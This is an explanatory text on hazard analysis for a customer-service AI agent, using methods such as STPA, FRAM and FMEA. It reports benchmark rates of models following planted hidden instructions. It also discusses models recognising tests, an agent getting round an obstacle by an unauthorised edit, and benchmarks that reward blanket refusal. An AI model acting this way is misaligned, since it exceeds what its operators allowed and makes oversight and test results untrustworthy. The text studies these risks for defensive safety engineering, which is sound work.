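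To test for **erroneous output**, the tester compares the whole database with the expected result, not just the customer's own record. The expected results need checking too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a well-known simulation of airline customer service but kept only 26 of its 50 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common safety violations it measured in this simulation.

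Tests should also include several wordings of each request. Rabanser and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of every task and found that some models did noticeably worse on them. Most models handled technical faults better than rephrased requests.

**Malfunction.** The same study made tools and logins fail with a probability of 0.2. It divided each model's success rate with faults by its success rate without them, and most models scored close to the maximum. But a final success rate can hide a malfunction. If an address change succeeds on the third attempt at 7 pm, it is correct but too late for the engineer, so the boiler company's test must record times and count commands. A useful test case is to let the database extend a service contract, then delete the confirmation before the agent sees it and check whether the agent extends the contract again.

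### Why one run is not enough

The same agent can succeed at a task in the morning and fail at it in the afternoon. Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts, with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a task, and the attempts are independent, the values for five attempts are very different:

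pass@5 = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%

pass^5 = 0.9⁵ = 59%

Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several versions of the code and keep the best. A customer who reports a new address gets one attempt, so pass^k is a more useful measure of the boiler company's agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only the success rate for a single attempt, and that they too often estimate it from one run.

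Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They scored consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers' combined measure of reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy rose considerably.

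*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of inconsistency that a single run would miss. An agent based on a Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. On a set of 50 tasks, the share whose results varied between runs ranged from 18% to 46%, depending on the model.

But repeated runs of the same ticket don't replace runs of different tickets. In the same data, the correlation between repeated scores on one task was 0.78. By the formula that converts correlated judges into independent votes, five runs of one task count as about 1.2 different tasks for estimating the average. A tester who runs 1,000 tickets five times each therefore can't use 5,000 as *n* in the 3/*n* formula.

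Some failures also happen on every run, so a design that retries would not help with them. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents doing data analysis correctly choose whether to continue, take another route or stop. On the tasks that called for another route, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent got 11.1% of tasks right on all three.

### What existing safety tests cover

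A company might hope to save work by using published tests. Li and colleagues examined 40 agent safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They counted how many had each of ten risks as a main focus, and some had more than one. The next table approximately matches seven of these risks to rows of the hazard table.

| Function and failure condition | Closest risk in the analysis | Benchmarks |
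|---|---|---|
| Perceive: inadvertent activation | Hidden instructions | 5 |
| Perceive: inadvertent activation or erroneous output | Corrupted memory | 7 |
| Plan: inadvertent activation or erroneous output | Meeting a goal in ways that break the rules | 4 |
| Call tools: inadvertent activation or erroneous output | Tool misuse | 5 |
| Communicate: inadvertent activation | Privacy | 6 |
| Stop when told: loss of function | Autonomy and control | 6 |
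| Any function: malfunction | Robustness and reliability | 0 |

The remaining three risks are deliberate misuse, groups of agents, and harm to the surroundings, which mostly means household robots.

Malfunction is the largest gap in the benchmarks. Seven of the 40 touch on robustness, but none makes it a main focus. Loss of function is covered little better. Twenty-four benchmarks measure only safety, so an agent that refused every request could get a perfect score on them, and only one benchmark sets out to measure unnecessary refusals. None tests what happens when an agent shortens its own working text and drops a safety instruction, although Li and colleagues cite real incidents of this.

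Four of the benchmarks agreed no better than chance on which models are safest. Their rankings had an agreement coefficient of 0.10, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they have nothing in common.

| Model | Carries out harmful requests (AgentHarm) | Obeys hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | Obeys hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Breaks rules to meet a target (ODCV-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
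| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because obeying a criminal and obeying a hidden instruction are different failures. InjecAgent also adds little to a ranking, since ten models tied at zero. But AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test hidden instructions, and two of these models followed every planted instruction in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues explain the 100% scores on AgentDojo by saying that very capable models follow every instruction, including planted ones, but that doesn't explain the zeros on InjecAgent.

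The boiler company therefore can't copy a rate from a benchmark into its hazard table. It can still get ideas for tickets from published tests, and a poor score is a good reason to look more closely at a row.

### When a model recognises a test

All these rates assume that the agent behaves in a test as it does at work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used a simple classifier of models' internal activity to examine whether six openly available models distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. The classifier scored above 0.7 for every model at the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model had recognised a test. A company that searches its logs for remarks such as "this looks like a test" would probably miss most cases.

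Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, with openly available reasoning models, it had at most a small effect on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument" and cites research in which recognising a test, acting on it and controlling that recognition varied independently.

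The boiler company can make the test harder for the agent to recognise by using old tickets, with their original typing errors, on a full copy of the database. It can then compare the agent's decisions in the test with those it made when the same tickets first arrived. Some will differ by chance, so the company should run each ticket several times. If the agent is consistently more careful in the test, the measured failure rate is too low. More trials would not correct this, because a model that always recognised the test could pass 22 million trials and still fail in real use. A limit inside the database works the same way whether or not the model recognises a test.

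### From a row to a requirement, a test and a runtime check

One of the failure conditions the boiler company rates as hazardous is the agent sending a customer's new address to her former partner. The target is at most 1 in 730,000 tickets, and the company can't show that it meets this target by testing the agent alone.

The company therefore requires the mail program to deliver the agent's messages only to addresses on the staff list. In the first test, an engineer tries to send messages to outside addresses by every available route, including copies, blind copies and automatic replies. The mail program is ordinary code, so a few dozen well-chosen attempts can cover its rules. In the second test, the agent receives 3,000 different tickets that ask it to copy in an outsider. If it never tries to do so, it would probably try on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tickets in general.

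At runtime, the mail program records every message it blocks. Each one is a failure of the agent that harmed nobody, so the company can measure the agent's failure rate on real tickets, where the agent can't behave differently because it recognises a test. The company also plants a message to an outside address every few hours to check that the block still works.

Other rows need different checks:

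| Row | Requirement | Test | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call tools, malfunction: a service contract runs two extra years instead of one | The database accepts each planned step once | Delete the confirmation after a successful command | Count repeated commands for each ticket |
| Call tools, erroneous output: every household gets one family's address | The database rejects an address command that affects more than one record | Send commands without a customer number | Alert staff to every rejected command |
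| Correct a customer record, loss of function: a valid change never happens | At least 72 of 73 valid changes reach the database in time | Send valid requests in many wordings | List unfinished tickets for staff at 5 pm |

The loss-of-function row is minor in most cases, and the company needs only about 220 clean trials to test it directly.

### When a change voids the result

For any modification to an approved aircraft, the FAA wants at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. The outcome can range from a statement that the analysis is still valid to a new plan for showing compliance. The boiler company can apply the same rule to changes to its agent.

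| Change | Results that no longer count | Results that still count |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new standing instructions | All tests of the agent's behaviour | Tests of limits in the database and mail program |
| New tool, or new fields in the database | Tests of functions that use it, and of limits that may not cover it | Tests of unrelated functions |
| New kinds of tickets | Estimated rates for real work | Results for the old kinds of tickets |
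| Ten times as many tickets | None, but each target becomes ten times as strict | All measured rates |

Changes can also come from outside the company. A model provider may update its model, or a supplier may change the date format in its records. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, even if the company has changed nothing.

After a model change, the company can run the old and new versions several times on the same tickets and compare how many times each version succeeds on each ticket. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a paired statistical test for this, which can detect an improvement from one success to two on the same task even if neither version succeeds every time. The test cannot show whether a one-in-a-million failure has become more common, because neither version is likely to produce one in so few runs.

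How long the company keeps a model version also limits what it can learn from normal operation. In six months, the agent handles about 36,500 tickets. Even if none of them leads to a particular failure, the upper bound on that failure's rate is about 1 in 12,000. That would meet the target for a major condition, 1 in 7,300, but it is 60 times too high for a hazardous one. The FAA lets applicants take extra precautions where data are lacking and relax them as service experience builds up, for example by checking a system less often. The boiler company could relax its precautions for major conditions in the same way, but six months without a failure would not justify removing the limit on who receives the agent's messages.

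## Checking what the table has missed

An analyst could spend an afternoon filling all sixteen cells for perceiving, planning, tool calling and communicating with entries like "the agent makes a bad plan" and "the agent sends a wrong message", and learn nothing. The table would look as complete as one that took a month of talking to staff. Aviation guidance gives little help in telling the two tables apart, since it mostly prescribes which columns to include.

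An analyst can find most of the empty rows by asking three questions, which are an adaptation and don't come from any standard. Does the row describe an effect concretely enough that a stranger could tell who is worse off and how? Did it change a requirement, a limit or a test? Would the text fit any agent? If the row would still make sense for an airline's booking agent after changing "customer" to "passenger", it contains nothing specific to boilers or their owners.

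The first version of the row below fails on all three counts.

| | First version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | Plan, erroneous output: the agent makes an incorrect plan | Plan, erroneous output: a landlord writes that she has moved, and the agent plans to move her tenants' boiler to her new address as well |
| Effect | Poor data quality and possible harm to customers | The recall letter goes to the landlord's new home, which has a different boiler. She throws the letter away, and her tenants keep using a dangerous one |
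| Severity | Major | Catastrophic |
| Requirement | Staff monitor the agent | The database lets the agent change where a customer lives, but not where a boiler is |
| Test | Check that plans are accurate | Send changes of address from customers who own several properties |

The analyst could not have written the second version without asking a support clerk which customers have more than one address. The answer also exposed a gap in the specification, which lets a customer's ticket change her "address" but doesn't define whether that is her home or the boiler's location.

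A row can be useful even if it leads to no changes. If an existing requirement covers the failure, the analyst should name that requirement. If a condition can't apply to a function, giving a one-line reason is better than inventing a hazard.

These questions test the rows that exist, but they can't find the missing ones. For a rough estimate of how many are missing, two analysts can fill in the table separately. Suppose that one finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second analyst found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the hazards there are, the total is:

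24 ÷ 0.6 = 40

Together the two analysts have found 36 of an estimated 40 or so hazards, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both analysts tend to overlook the same hazards, which is likely if they use the same method. Analysts who rely on the four failure conditions tend to overlook hazards that arise when the agent meets its specification, because each condition describes a departure from the specification.

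### Harm when every function works

Suppose a support worker at the boiler company asks the agent to switch 40 households from letters to email to save postage. She is authorized to ask, and 40 is under the limit of 50. The agent changes the right records and reports the changes accurately. Several households rarely read their email, and one later misses a recall notice.

None of the sixteen cells describes this. The outward function "make other changes that staff request" also worked, because the agent made only the change she meant. The analyst can find the hazard only by asking who could be harmed if the agent did exactly what the specification requires, which is the UK Ministry of Defence's question about normal performance. The answer leads to a new requirement that the company send every recall notice by post, whatever the customer's usual setting.

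A sound action can also rest on outdated information. On Thursday, the agent reads two records for one household and plans to merge them. On Friday, the company's recall team adds a recall mark to the older record. On Monday, the data manager approves the plan, and the agent carries it out within ten minutes. It copies every field listed in the plan and removes the older record. The recall mark is lost because the plan doesn't list it.

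Each inner function met its specification. The agent's account of the records was true before planning, as the table requires. The plan was correct when the agent made it, every command ran once on the right records, and the check found no difference between the plan and the database. The outward function "merge duplicate records" still produced an erroneous output, but the company can find nothing to repair in the inner rows.

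The weakness is in the specification for perceiving, which should require an account that is still true when the command runs. The database can enforce this by giving each record a version number that increases with every change. The agent includes in its command the number it read on Thursday, and the database rejects the command if the number has changed since.

### Is a competent, unrequested action "inadvertent"?

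Suppose the database refuses a new address because its postcode is not on the company's list of valid postcodes. The agent has permission to edit that list, so it adds the postcode, saves the address and closes the ticket. Nobody asked it to edit the list. The edit was not "inadvertent" in the everyday sense, because the agent chose it to complete its task and carried it out competently.

The agent's edit to the list is still an inadvertent activation under the definition used for the four conditions, because nothing called for the edit or authorised it. The definition applies regardless of how the action came about, which is useful because the effect on customers is the same whether the agent edited the list by mistake or to get round an obstacle. An analyst who finds "inadvertent" misleading could call the condition "unauthorised activation" instead.

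The causes still need separate attention. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a false sensor reading activated a function that should have stayed off, so engineers could look for ways to prevent or detect false readings. With the postcode list, the agent had a real task, an obstacle and a permission that offered a way round it, so there is no false signal to look for. The same combination could produce the same action on every similar ticket, and if the company closes one route, the agent may find another. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that, in simulation, a leading model sometimes completed harmful actions that nobody had requested.

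A test that uses only tickets requiring no action would miss this kind of action, because the agent would have no obstacle to get round. The tester should therefore also send valid requests that the agent can't complete within its limits, and leave open an unauthorised way to complete them. The failure rate is the number of times the agent uses the unauthorised way, divided by the number of these requests.

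The company can allow for helpful initiative in the specification, for instance by authorising the agent to report mistakes such as a neighbour's misspelt street name to staff. Some people will object to counting an unauthorised correction as a failure, because it is helpful and does no harm. But if the agent makes such corrections without authorisation, the company learns what the agent considers helpful only after the change.

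### How STPA works

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to the decisions that could cause it, so it can find hazards in which nothing fails. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. The boiler company's example shows each of them.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a death caused by a boiler the company knew was dangerous. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard here is that a household has a recalled boiler but no recall mark. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that every household with a recalled boiler must have a recall mark.

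Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The control actions are the data manager's approvals, the staff's instructions and stop messages, and the agent's commands to the database. Query results and reports go the other way, as feedback. The recall team also changes the database directly, and the diagram shows that neither the agent nor the data manager is notified when it does.

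**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst then considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table shows them for the data manager's approval of a merger.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide the action | The manager is on holiday. A household keeps two records, and the recall mark is on the one with its old address, so the letter goes there |
| The controller provides the action, and it causes a hazard | The manager approves a merger of two different households in one building, and one of their two recall marks disappears |
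| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The manager approves a plan that the agent made before the recall team added a mark |
| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The manager gives a standing approval for "obvious" duplicates, which stays in force after the company changes the model |

The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, so a single approval would leave that row blank.

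**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe control action could happen. The manager might approve an outdated plan because her screen shows the plan but not the current records, because the recall team's changes never reach her, or because she deals with mergers only once a week. Each explanation suggests a different requirement, such as showing the records beside the plan, sending her an alert, or making every plan expire after a day. STPA calls the beliefs a controller acts on its process model, and the manager's had become wrong between Thursday and Monday.

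The four types resemble the four failure conditions. Not providing an action is much like a loss of function, and wrong timing or duration is much like a malfunction. But the second type covers more than any condition in the functional table, because it includes actions that are correct and authorised but still cause a hazard in the circumstances. The request to switch 40 households to email falls under this type. In STPA, the analyst also asks the same questions about the data manager as about the agent, whereas she appears only in the authority column of the functional table.

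The last stage is the hardest. Hawkins says it relies heavily on engineering knowledge and experience, and that no systematic method exists for it. Mylius is more optimistic and cites a structured approach from 2024 for writing loss scenarios.

### Ordinary variation that adds up to harm

An analyst using STPA still looks for a particular unsafe action. With the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), the analyst checks whether normal variation in several people's work could combine to cause harm. They describe each function by six characteristics, such as inputs, resources and time, and draw a line wherever the output of one function affects another. They then consider what would happen if several functions were only just acceptable at the same time.

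In January, for example, customers without heating write short, vague tickets. The agent's plans contain more assumptions, and the data manager has less time to read them. Each of these conditions is normal for January, but together they could let through a merger that somebody would have questioned in June.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies FRAM to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. The researchers modelled six functions, including writing code, reviewing it and monitoring the agent, and found four patterns that could weaken control even when nothing fails. The right-hand column of the table is an adaptation.

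| Pattern | At the AI company | At the boiler company |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards weaken together | Exceptions to permissions build up and monitoring rules disappear, under the same pressure to work faster | Staff raise the 50-record limit and read fewer reports, because nothing has gone wrong for months |
| The model changes overnight | Monitoring still suits the old model | Clerks look for the old model's typical mistakes, but the new one makes different ones |
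| The agent's work becomes the standard | Code and tests that the agent wrote become the reference for judging its later code | The agent checks new tickets against records that it changed earlier |
| The explanation guides the review | A reviewer reads the agent's explanation with the code and looks for agreement between them | The data manager reads the agent's reason for a merger before looking at the two records |

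The first pattern is the most serious for a hazard table, because the table describes the system as it was when the analyst wrote it. If a rating depends on a clerk examining every proposal, the rating will stay in the table after the clerk has begun to skim. The company could track measures that would reveal this, such as the time spent on each approval and the share of planted errors that clerks reject, and review the affected rows if those measures worsen.

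FRAM has its own limits. It works best when the analyst observes how people actually do a job, but the researchers had only public documents, which describe how people are supposed to do it. The method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it would not cover an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring. It normally treats technical functions as steady, an assumption the researchers had to drop for a language model. They also discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

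### What STPA has found in AI systems

The researchers who studied the coding agent considered FMEA and HAZOP before choosing STPA and FRAM. They decided against FMEA because it catalogues the failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that come from interactions, and against HAZOP because it assumes a process with well-defined steps and a clear design intent. These are reasonable arguments, but the researchers didn't run either method, so they have no evidence of what it would have missed. They did not list FHA as an alternative.

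Their STPA produced several scenarios about delay. In one, the safety team orders a copy of the agent to shut down only after the copy has done harm. The team may have recognised the problem in time but had to wait for an internal decision, or the warning may have sat in a queue. Everyone follows the procedure, but it is too slow. The boiler company has a similar weakness, since a ten-second limit on obeying a stop message doesn't help if a clerk has to find a supervisor before sending one.

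The researchers also used a related method, meant for early designs, to examine published safety frameworks. They recorded about 50 points where the published structure was incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the sources named someone who could expand the use of a model, but no one with matching authority to restrict it. The researchers caution that such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. A functional table would probably not lead an analyst to ask who can restrict an agent's use, because restricting use is not one of the agent's functions.

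Mylius also found causes outside the technology. He applied STPA to an imaginary research agent at an AI company. The scenario came from an earlier outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, then traced one loss and one hazard to four unsafe control actions. The causes he found included commercial pressure to keep a deployment running after a warning, staff without the authority to stop it, and a safeguard that nobody had confirmed was working.

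He concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. This is a modest claim, since the earlier outline was not meant to be exhaustive, and he acknowledges that other systematic methods might have reached similar results. The strongest practical evidence he cites is a Google pilot study on the reliability of its services. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led the company to prevent at least four major incidents if it had done the analysis in advance. The small amount of work required is encouraging, although the study did not examine a language-model agent.

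*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct route from hazard to safeguard. Its hypothetical example is an agent with tools to list calendar events, change them and send email. A user books a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. Although no attacker is involved and each tool works properly, the agent reveals the appointment when it moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

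Doshi and colleagues list the people affected, what each of them values, and the loss that would follow if the agent disregarded it. They then write requirements and turn them into rules that a program outside the agent can enforce. One rule keeps anything private to the recipient out of every email, and another requires an email to each participant after every change to an event. The rules allow some actions automatically, block others, and require the user's confirmation for the rest.

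They checked the rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, whose software searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the search soon found sequences that leaked private data. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. But the search covered a model of the agent, not a running one. The result also depends on somebody or something supplying correct labels for private data.

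A functional table could also have caught the leak in this example, because an analyst who had listed "keep private information private" as a function would have asked what happens when it fails. The steps Doshi and colleagues describe leave out STPA's control structure and its four types of unsafe control action, so the example is better evidence for enforceable rules than for STPA as a whole.

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of prompts for the last stage of STPA. For each part of a control loop, the table links a characteristic of AI to a way of losing control. For instance, an AI system's speed may leave a human controller with an outdated process model. The researchers tried the prompts on an imaginary agent that monitors chat messages for bomb threats, and found the method straightforward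 and many of the prompts relevant.

Prompts that apply to many systems can help an analyst start, but copying them into a hazard table would produce rows that fit any agent. For example, "AI development outpaces regulation", one of the characteristics in Barrett and colleagues' table, is too general to identify an effect on a household or a test that the boiler company could run. Barrett and colleagues present their table as an aid to thinking and do not claim it is complete. It covers only systems in operation in which a person controls a system that contains an AI, and it excludes systems with several interacting agents.

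All four studies used imaginary systems, and none compared a team using STPA with a team using a functional table on the same system. They show that STPA can produce plausible hazards for AI agents, but not how many of those hazards a careful FHA would miss.

### What the number of findings can show

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study for the US road safety regulator, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018). It applied both HAZOP and STPA to a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane.

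For the HAZOP, they listed 24 functions and combined them with seven guide words: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked function. One function calculates how much steering will bring the car back to its intended path. Under "incorrect direction", it calculates the right amount but steers the wrong way. Under "locked function", it gives the same answer wherever the car is. The result is very close to a functional table with seven failure conditions instead of four.

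The STPA covered six control actions, three by the lane-centring system and three by the driver. The count of causes in the last row comes from Hawkins.

| | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 functions | 6 control actions |
| Ways to go wrong | 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard | 48 unsafe control actions, all of which could lead to a hazard |
| Hazards for the whole vehicle | 5 | 6 |
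| Causes | Not counted | More than 1,000 |

The totals of 113 malfunctions and 1,000 causes don't show that STPA found more, because a malfunction is something that goes wrong and a cause is a reason for it. A single malfunction, such as steering the wrong way, could have dozens of causes. Becker and colleagues used the HAZOP only to identify hazards, and looked for causes with STPA and a separate FMEA.

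The number of unsafe control actions is no better a measure. Each one began as a cell in a large grid of actions and circumstances, and the researchers used an algorithm to merge overlapping cells. Without the merging, STPA would have produced far more than 48. They also warn that the number of malfunctions depends on how the analyst defines the functions, interprets the guide words and judges the results. An analyst who split every function in two could nearly double the HAZOP total without finding any new dangers.

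The function "store data" had six malfunctions, none of which led to a hazard. Examining them was still worthwhile because it gave the analysts a reason to set the function aside.

The two lists of hazards for the whole vehicle were almost the same. STPA added one, in which neither the driver nor the car is steering. The analysts decided that it belonged under an existing hazard, a poor handover between driver and car, so both methods produced the same five hazards in the end.

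The extra hazard nevertheless illustrates how the methods differ. Some lane-centring systems switch themselves off if the driver stops paying attention. "Deactivate if operator engagement is inadequate" is one of the 24 functions, and the guide words prompt the analyst to consider the system failing to switch off or switching off at the wrong moment. The STPA includes the hazard of the system switching off as designed while the driver is looking elsewhere. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which inattentive drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others suggesting that a driver's attention takes about ten seconds to return to the road. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and 280 metres in ten.

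The boiler company's agent has a similar handover. If it reaches its time limit at 6:05 pm and passes a half-finished merger to the staff, it has stopped as designed, but nobody will take over until morning.

A single project ran both analyses and combined the results, so the study can't show what two independent teams would have found. It also considered only faults in the electronics, which excludes cases such as a camera that misses the lane markings in poor light even though nothing is broken. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) later covered hazards of that kind, which are closer to a language model's mistakes.

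The number of changed requirements would be a better measure than the number of findings. The lane-centring study produced 73 safety requirements, but it used STPA and the FMEA together, so the requirements can't be credited to either method alone. A fair test would have separate teams analyse the same agent for the same amount of time, each using a different method. Independent judges would then count the requirements each team added, and later incidents would show which hazards all the teams had missed. The boiler company could run a small version of this test on its old tickets by checking how many past corrections match a row the analyst wrote without seeing those corrections.

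### Language models as assistants

A language model can fill sixteen cells with fluent text in seconds, which makes it even easier to produce a table without substance. In tests of automated HAZOP published in 2026, only 19% to 37% of the generated scenarios were semantically valid, so an analyst would have had to reject or rewrite most of them. These figures also don't measure how many hazards the models missed.

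Models may be more useful for small, well-defined parts of the work. Mylius argues that a systematic method makes their help more practical by dividing the analysis into steps that a person can trace and check. He also cites researchers who consider such help experimental until someone shows that it works. In the coding-agent study, one model proposed loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, and a separate instance sorted them into groups. The study's researchers warn that a model's suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider, and they describe their findings as candidates rather than a complete list.

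To reduce that influence, the analyst should write a first version of each row alone and only then ask a model for additions. If the same model also runs the agent, it may miss the same problems when reviewing the table as it does when running the agent. Even a different model would share many of its errors.

The analyst can also ask the model to cite a real incident report for each proposed hazard. Somebody then has to confirm that the report exists and describes the same failure. A matching incident shows that the hazard is possible, at least in the system where it happened, but the same chain of events may not be possible at the boiler company, where the agent may have different permissions.

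A table built only from incidents would also miss what people tend not to report, such as late warnings. If the analyst can explain step by step how a hazard would reach a household, its row should stay, with the note "no known case". The landlord's boiler might well be such a row, and a support clerk is more likely to suggest it than a model that has never interacted with the company's customers.

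## Whether the functional table can replace a list of component faults

Many engineers would start with the parts of the boiler company's agent rather than its functions. They would list each part, such as the model, tools and passwords, with the ways it could fail. A company that already has a functional table might reasonably ask whether it also needs this component fault list, since somebody has to maintain the list and both documents seem to cover the same accidents.

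### Reasons to drop the component list

A row in the functional table still applies after the model is replaced, but notes about how the old model failed, such as by misreading dates, may no longer be true.

A learned model is also hard to divide into parts. A neural network has no component that an engineer can test separately and give a failure rate, as they could with a valve. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test case can therefore reach 100% on the usual measure of test coverage. The list of risk sources in *AgentDoG* does not divide the agent into parts either. Seven of its eight entries concern users, outside material and tools, and the eighth covers everything that can go wrong inside the agent, including hallucination, flawed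 reasoning and choosing the wrong tool.

Component lists also go out of date quickly. *AgentDoG* appeared in January 2026, and by May the same laboratory had revised its categories in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) because detailed risks change faster than any fixed list. The revision kept the three main headings but added entries for particular agents. For OpenClaw, an agent that keeps information between sessions, these included contaminated session data and bypassed approvals. For the coding agent Codex, they included destructive changes to the user's files.

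Finally, severity is a property of effects, and one fault can have many effects. A one-minute database outage may delay the correction of a phone number or leave a family with a dangerous boiler. Effects can also be much simpler than the parts that produce them. In an FAA example, an aircraft system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind, may have complex software and connections, but its potential failures can be reduced to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. These correspond to inadvertent activation, erroneous output and loss of function.

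### Reasons to keep it

A functional row doesn't name a cause, so an engineer can't tell from it what to repair. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* shows how much the causes of similar failures can differ. It compares runs of a coding agent on the same task with different skills, or with none, keeping the model, files and final test the same. It attributes a failure to a skill if the agent failed with that skill but passed without it or with a similar one. Removing doubtful and duplicate cases left 125 failures. The suggested repairs in the table are partly an adaptation.

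| Root cause | Failures | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's description leads the agent to misjudge where the skill applies | 2 | Rewrite the description |
| The skill relies on software that doesn't work in the task's environment | 5 | Replace or update the software |
| The agent changes its own environment, so its check differs from the final test | 8 | Fix the environment before the agent starts |
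| The skill requires so many steps that the agent can't finish | 4 | Remove steps |
| The agent gets a required element wrong | 46 | Separate examples from requirements |
| The agent leaves out a required element | 36 | Separate examples from requirements |
| The agent puts its work in the wrong place | 24 | Enforce the location that the task specifies |

In one task, for example, the agent had to calculate a country's net exports as a percentage of its GDP but calculated a plain ratio, so its figures were about 100 times too small. In another, the skill's example showed how to configure the search settings but not the model's, and the agent left out the model settings that the task required. In a functional table, most of the 125 failures would be erroneous outputs of "write code". That is enough to judge their effect, but it would not show an engineer which file to edit.

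Slow work raises the same problem. The researchers also found 182 runs in which the agent passed but used more time and text than in a comparison run, and at least one of the two more than doubled. Excessive testing and checking explained 67 of these cases, the length of the skill's text 43, and fragile software 22. If the delay mattered, an analyst would record every case as a malfunction, even though the causes need different fixes. Shortening the skill, for example, would not repair fragile software.

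This comparison is possible because a skill is a separate, removable part, which answers part of the argument about learned models. The model may be indivisible, but the company can change the instructions, tools and passwords around it separately, without retraining. The company should run both sides of the comparison several times before it concludes that a part is at fault.

Some parts are also dangerous whatever the agent does with them, such as a stored password or an unneeded permission to delete records.

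### Three levels of search in aviation

Aviation uses both functional tables and lists of component faults. The FAA asks applicants to look for failure conditions at three levels. The right-hand column of the table is an adaptation.

| Level | What the analyst examines | At the boiler company |
|---|---|---|
| Functions of the aeroplane | What happens if a function fails, whatever the design | Recall letters stop reaching a household |
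| Functions of each system | How the design performs its functions, using methods such as FMEA | The program that runs database commands loses a confirmation |
| Equipment | Hazards of the equipment itself, in normal operation as well as in failure | A stored password that works from any computer |

The equipment level covers items such as pressure bottles, chemical containers and energy supplies. A bottle can burst or leak toxic gas without affecting the function of its system, so an analyst who looked only at functions could miss the hazard. Similarly, the harm a stored password can cause depends little on how well the agent performs its work.

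FMEA can also miss failure modes. According to the FAA, analysts who work upwards from components typically identify only the dominant ones, such as the loss of a command signal. For a catastrophic condition, they may also have to consider obscure ones, such as an intermittent short circuit that prevents a monitor from detecting the fault. The FAA suggests using the results of top-down analysis, such as a fault tree, to decide where to look.

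The boiler company's database shows why this helps. An engineer who lists its faults will probably write "goes offline" and "refuses the command". But if an update command contains a customer number that doesn't exist, many databases accept the command, change no records and report no error. The engineer can easily leave this case off the list because nothing has broken. An analyst who starts from the functional row "staff believe that an address is correct, although it is not" has a reason to ask what could make a failed change look successful, and is much more likely to find this case.

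### Where a learned component fits

Current aviation work on machine learning keeps the FHA at the top and adds a separate process beneath it for the learned part. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard, states that an "FHA is still required". The draft treats one or more models and their data processing as a single "machine learning constituent". Safety engineers use their usual methods down to its boundary. Inside it, developers follow a process designed for data and training, because nobody can trace a model's internal design directly to the functions it serves.

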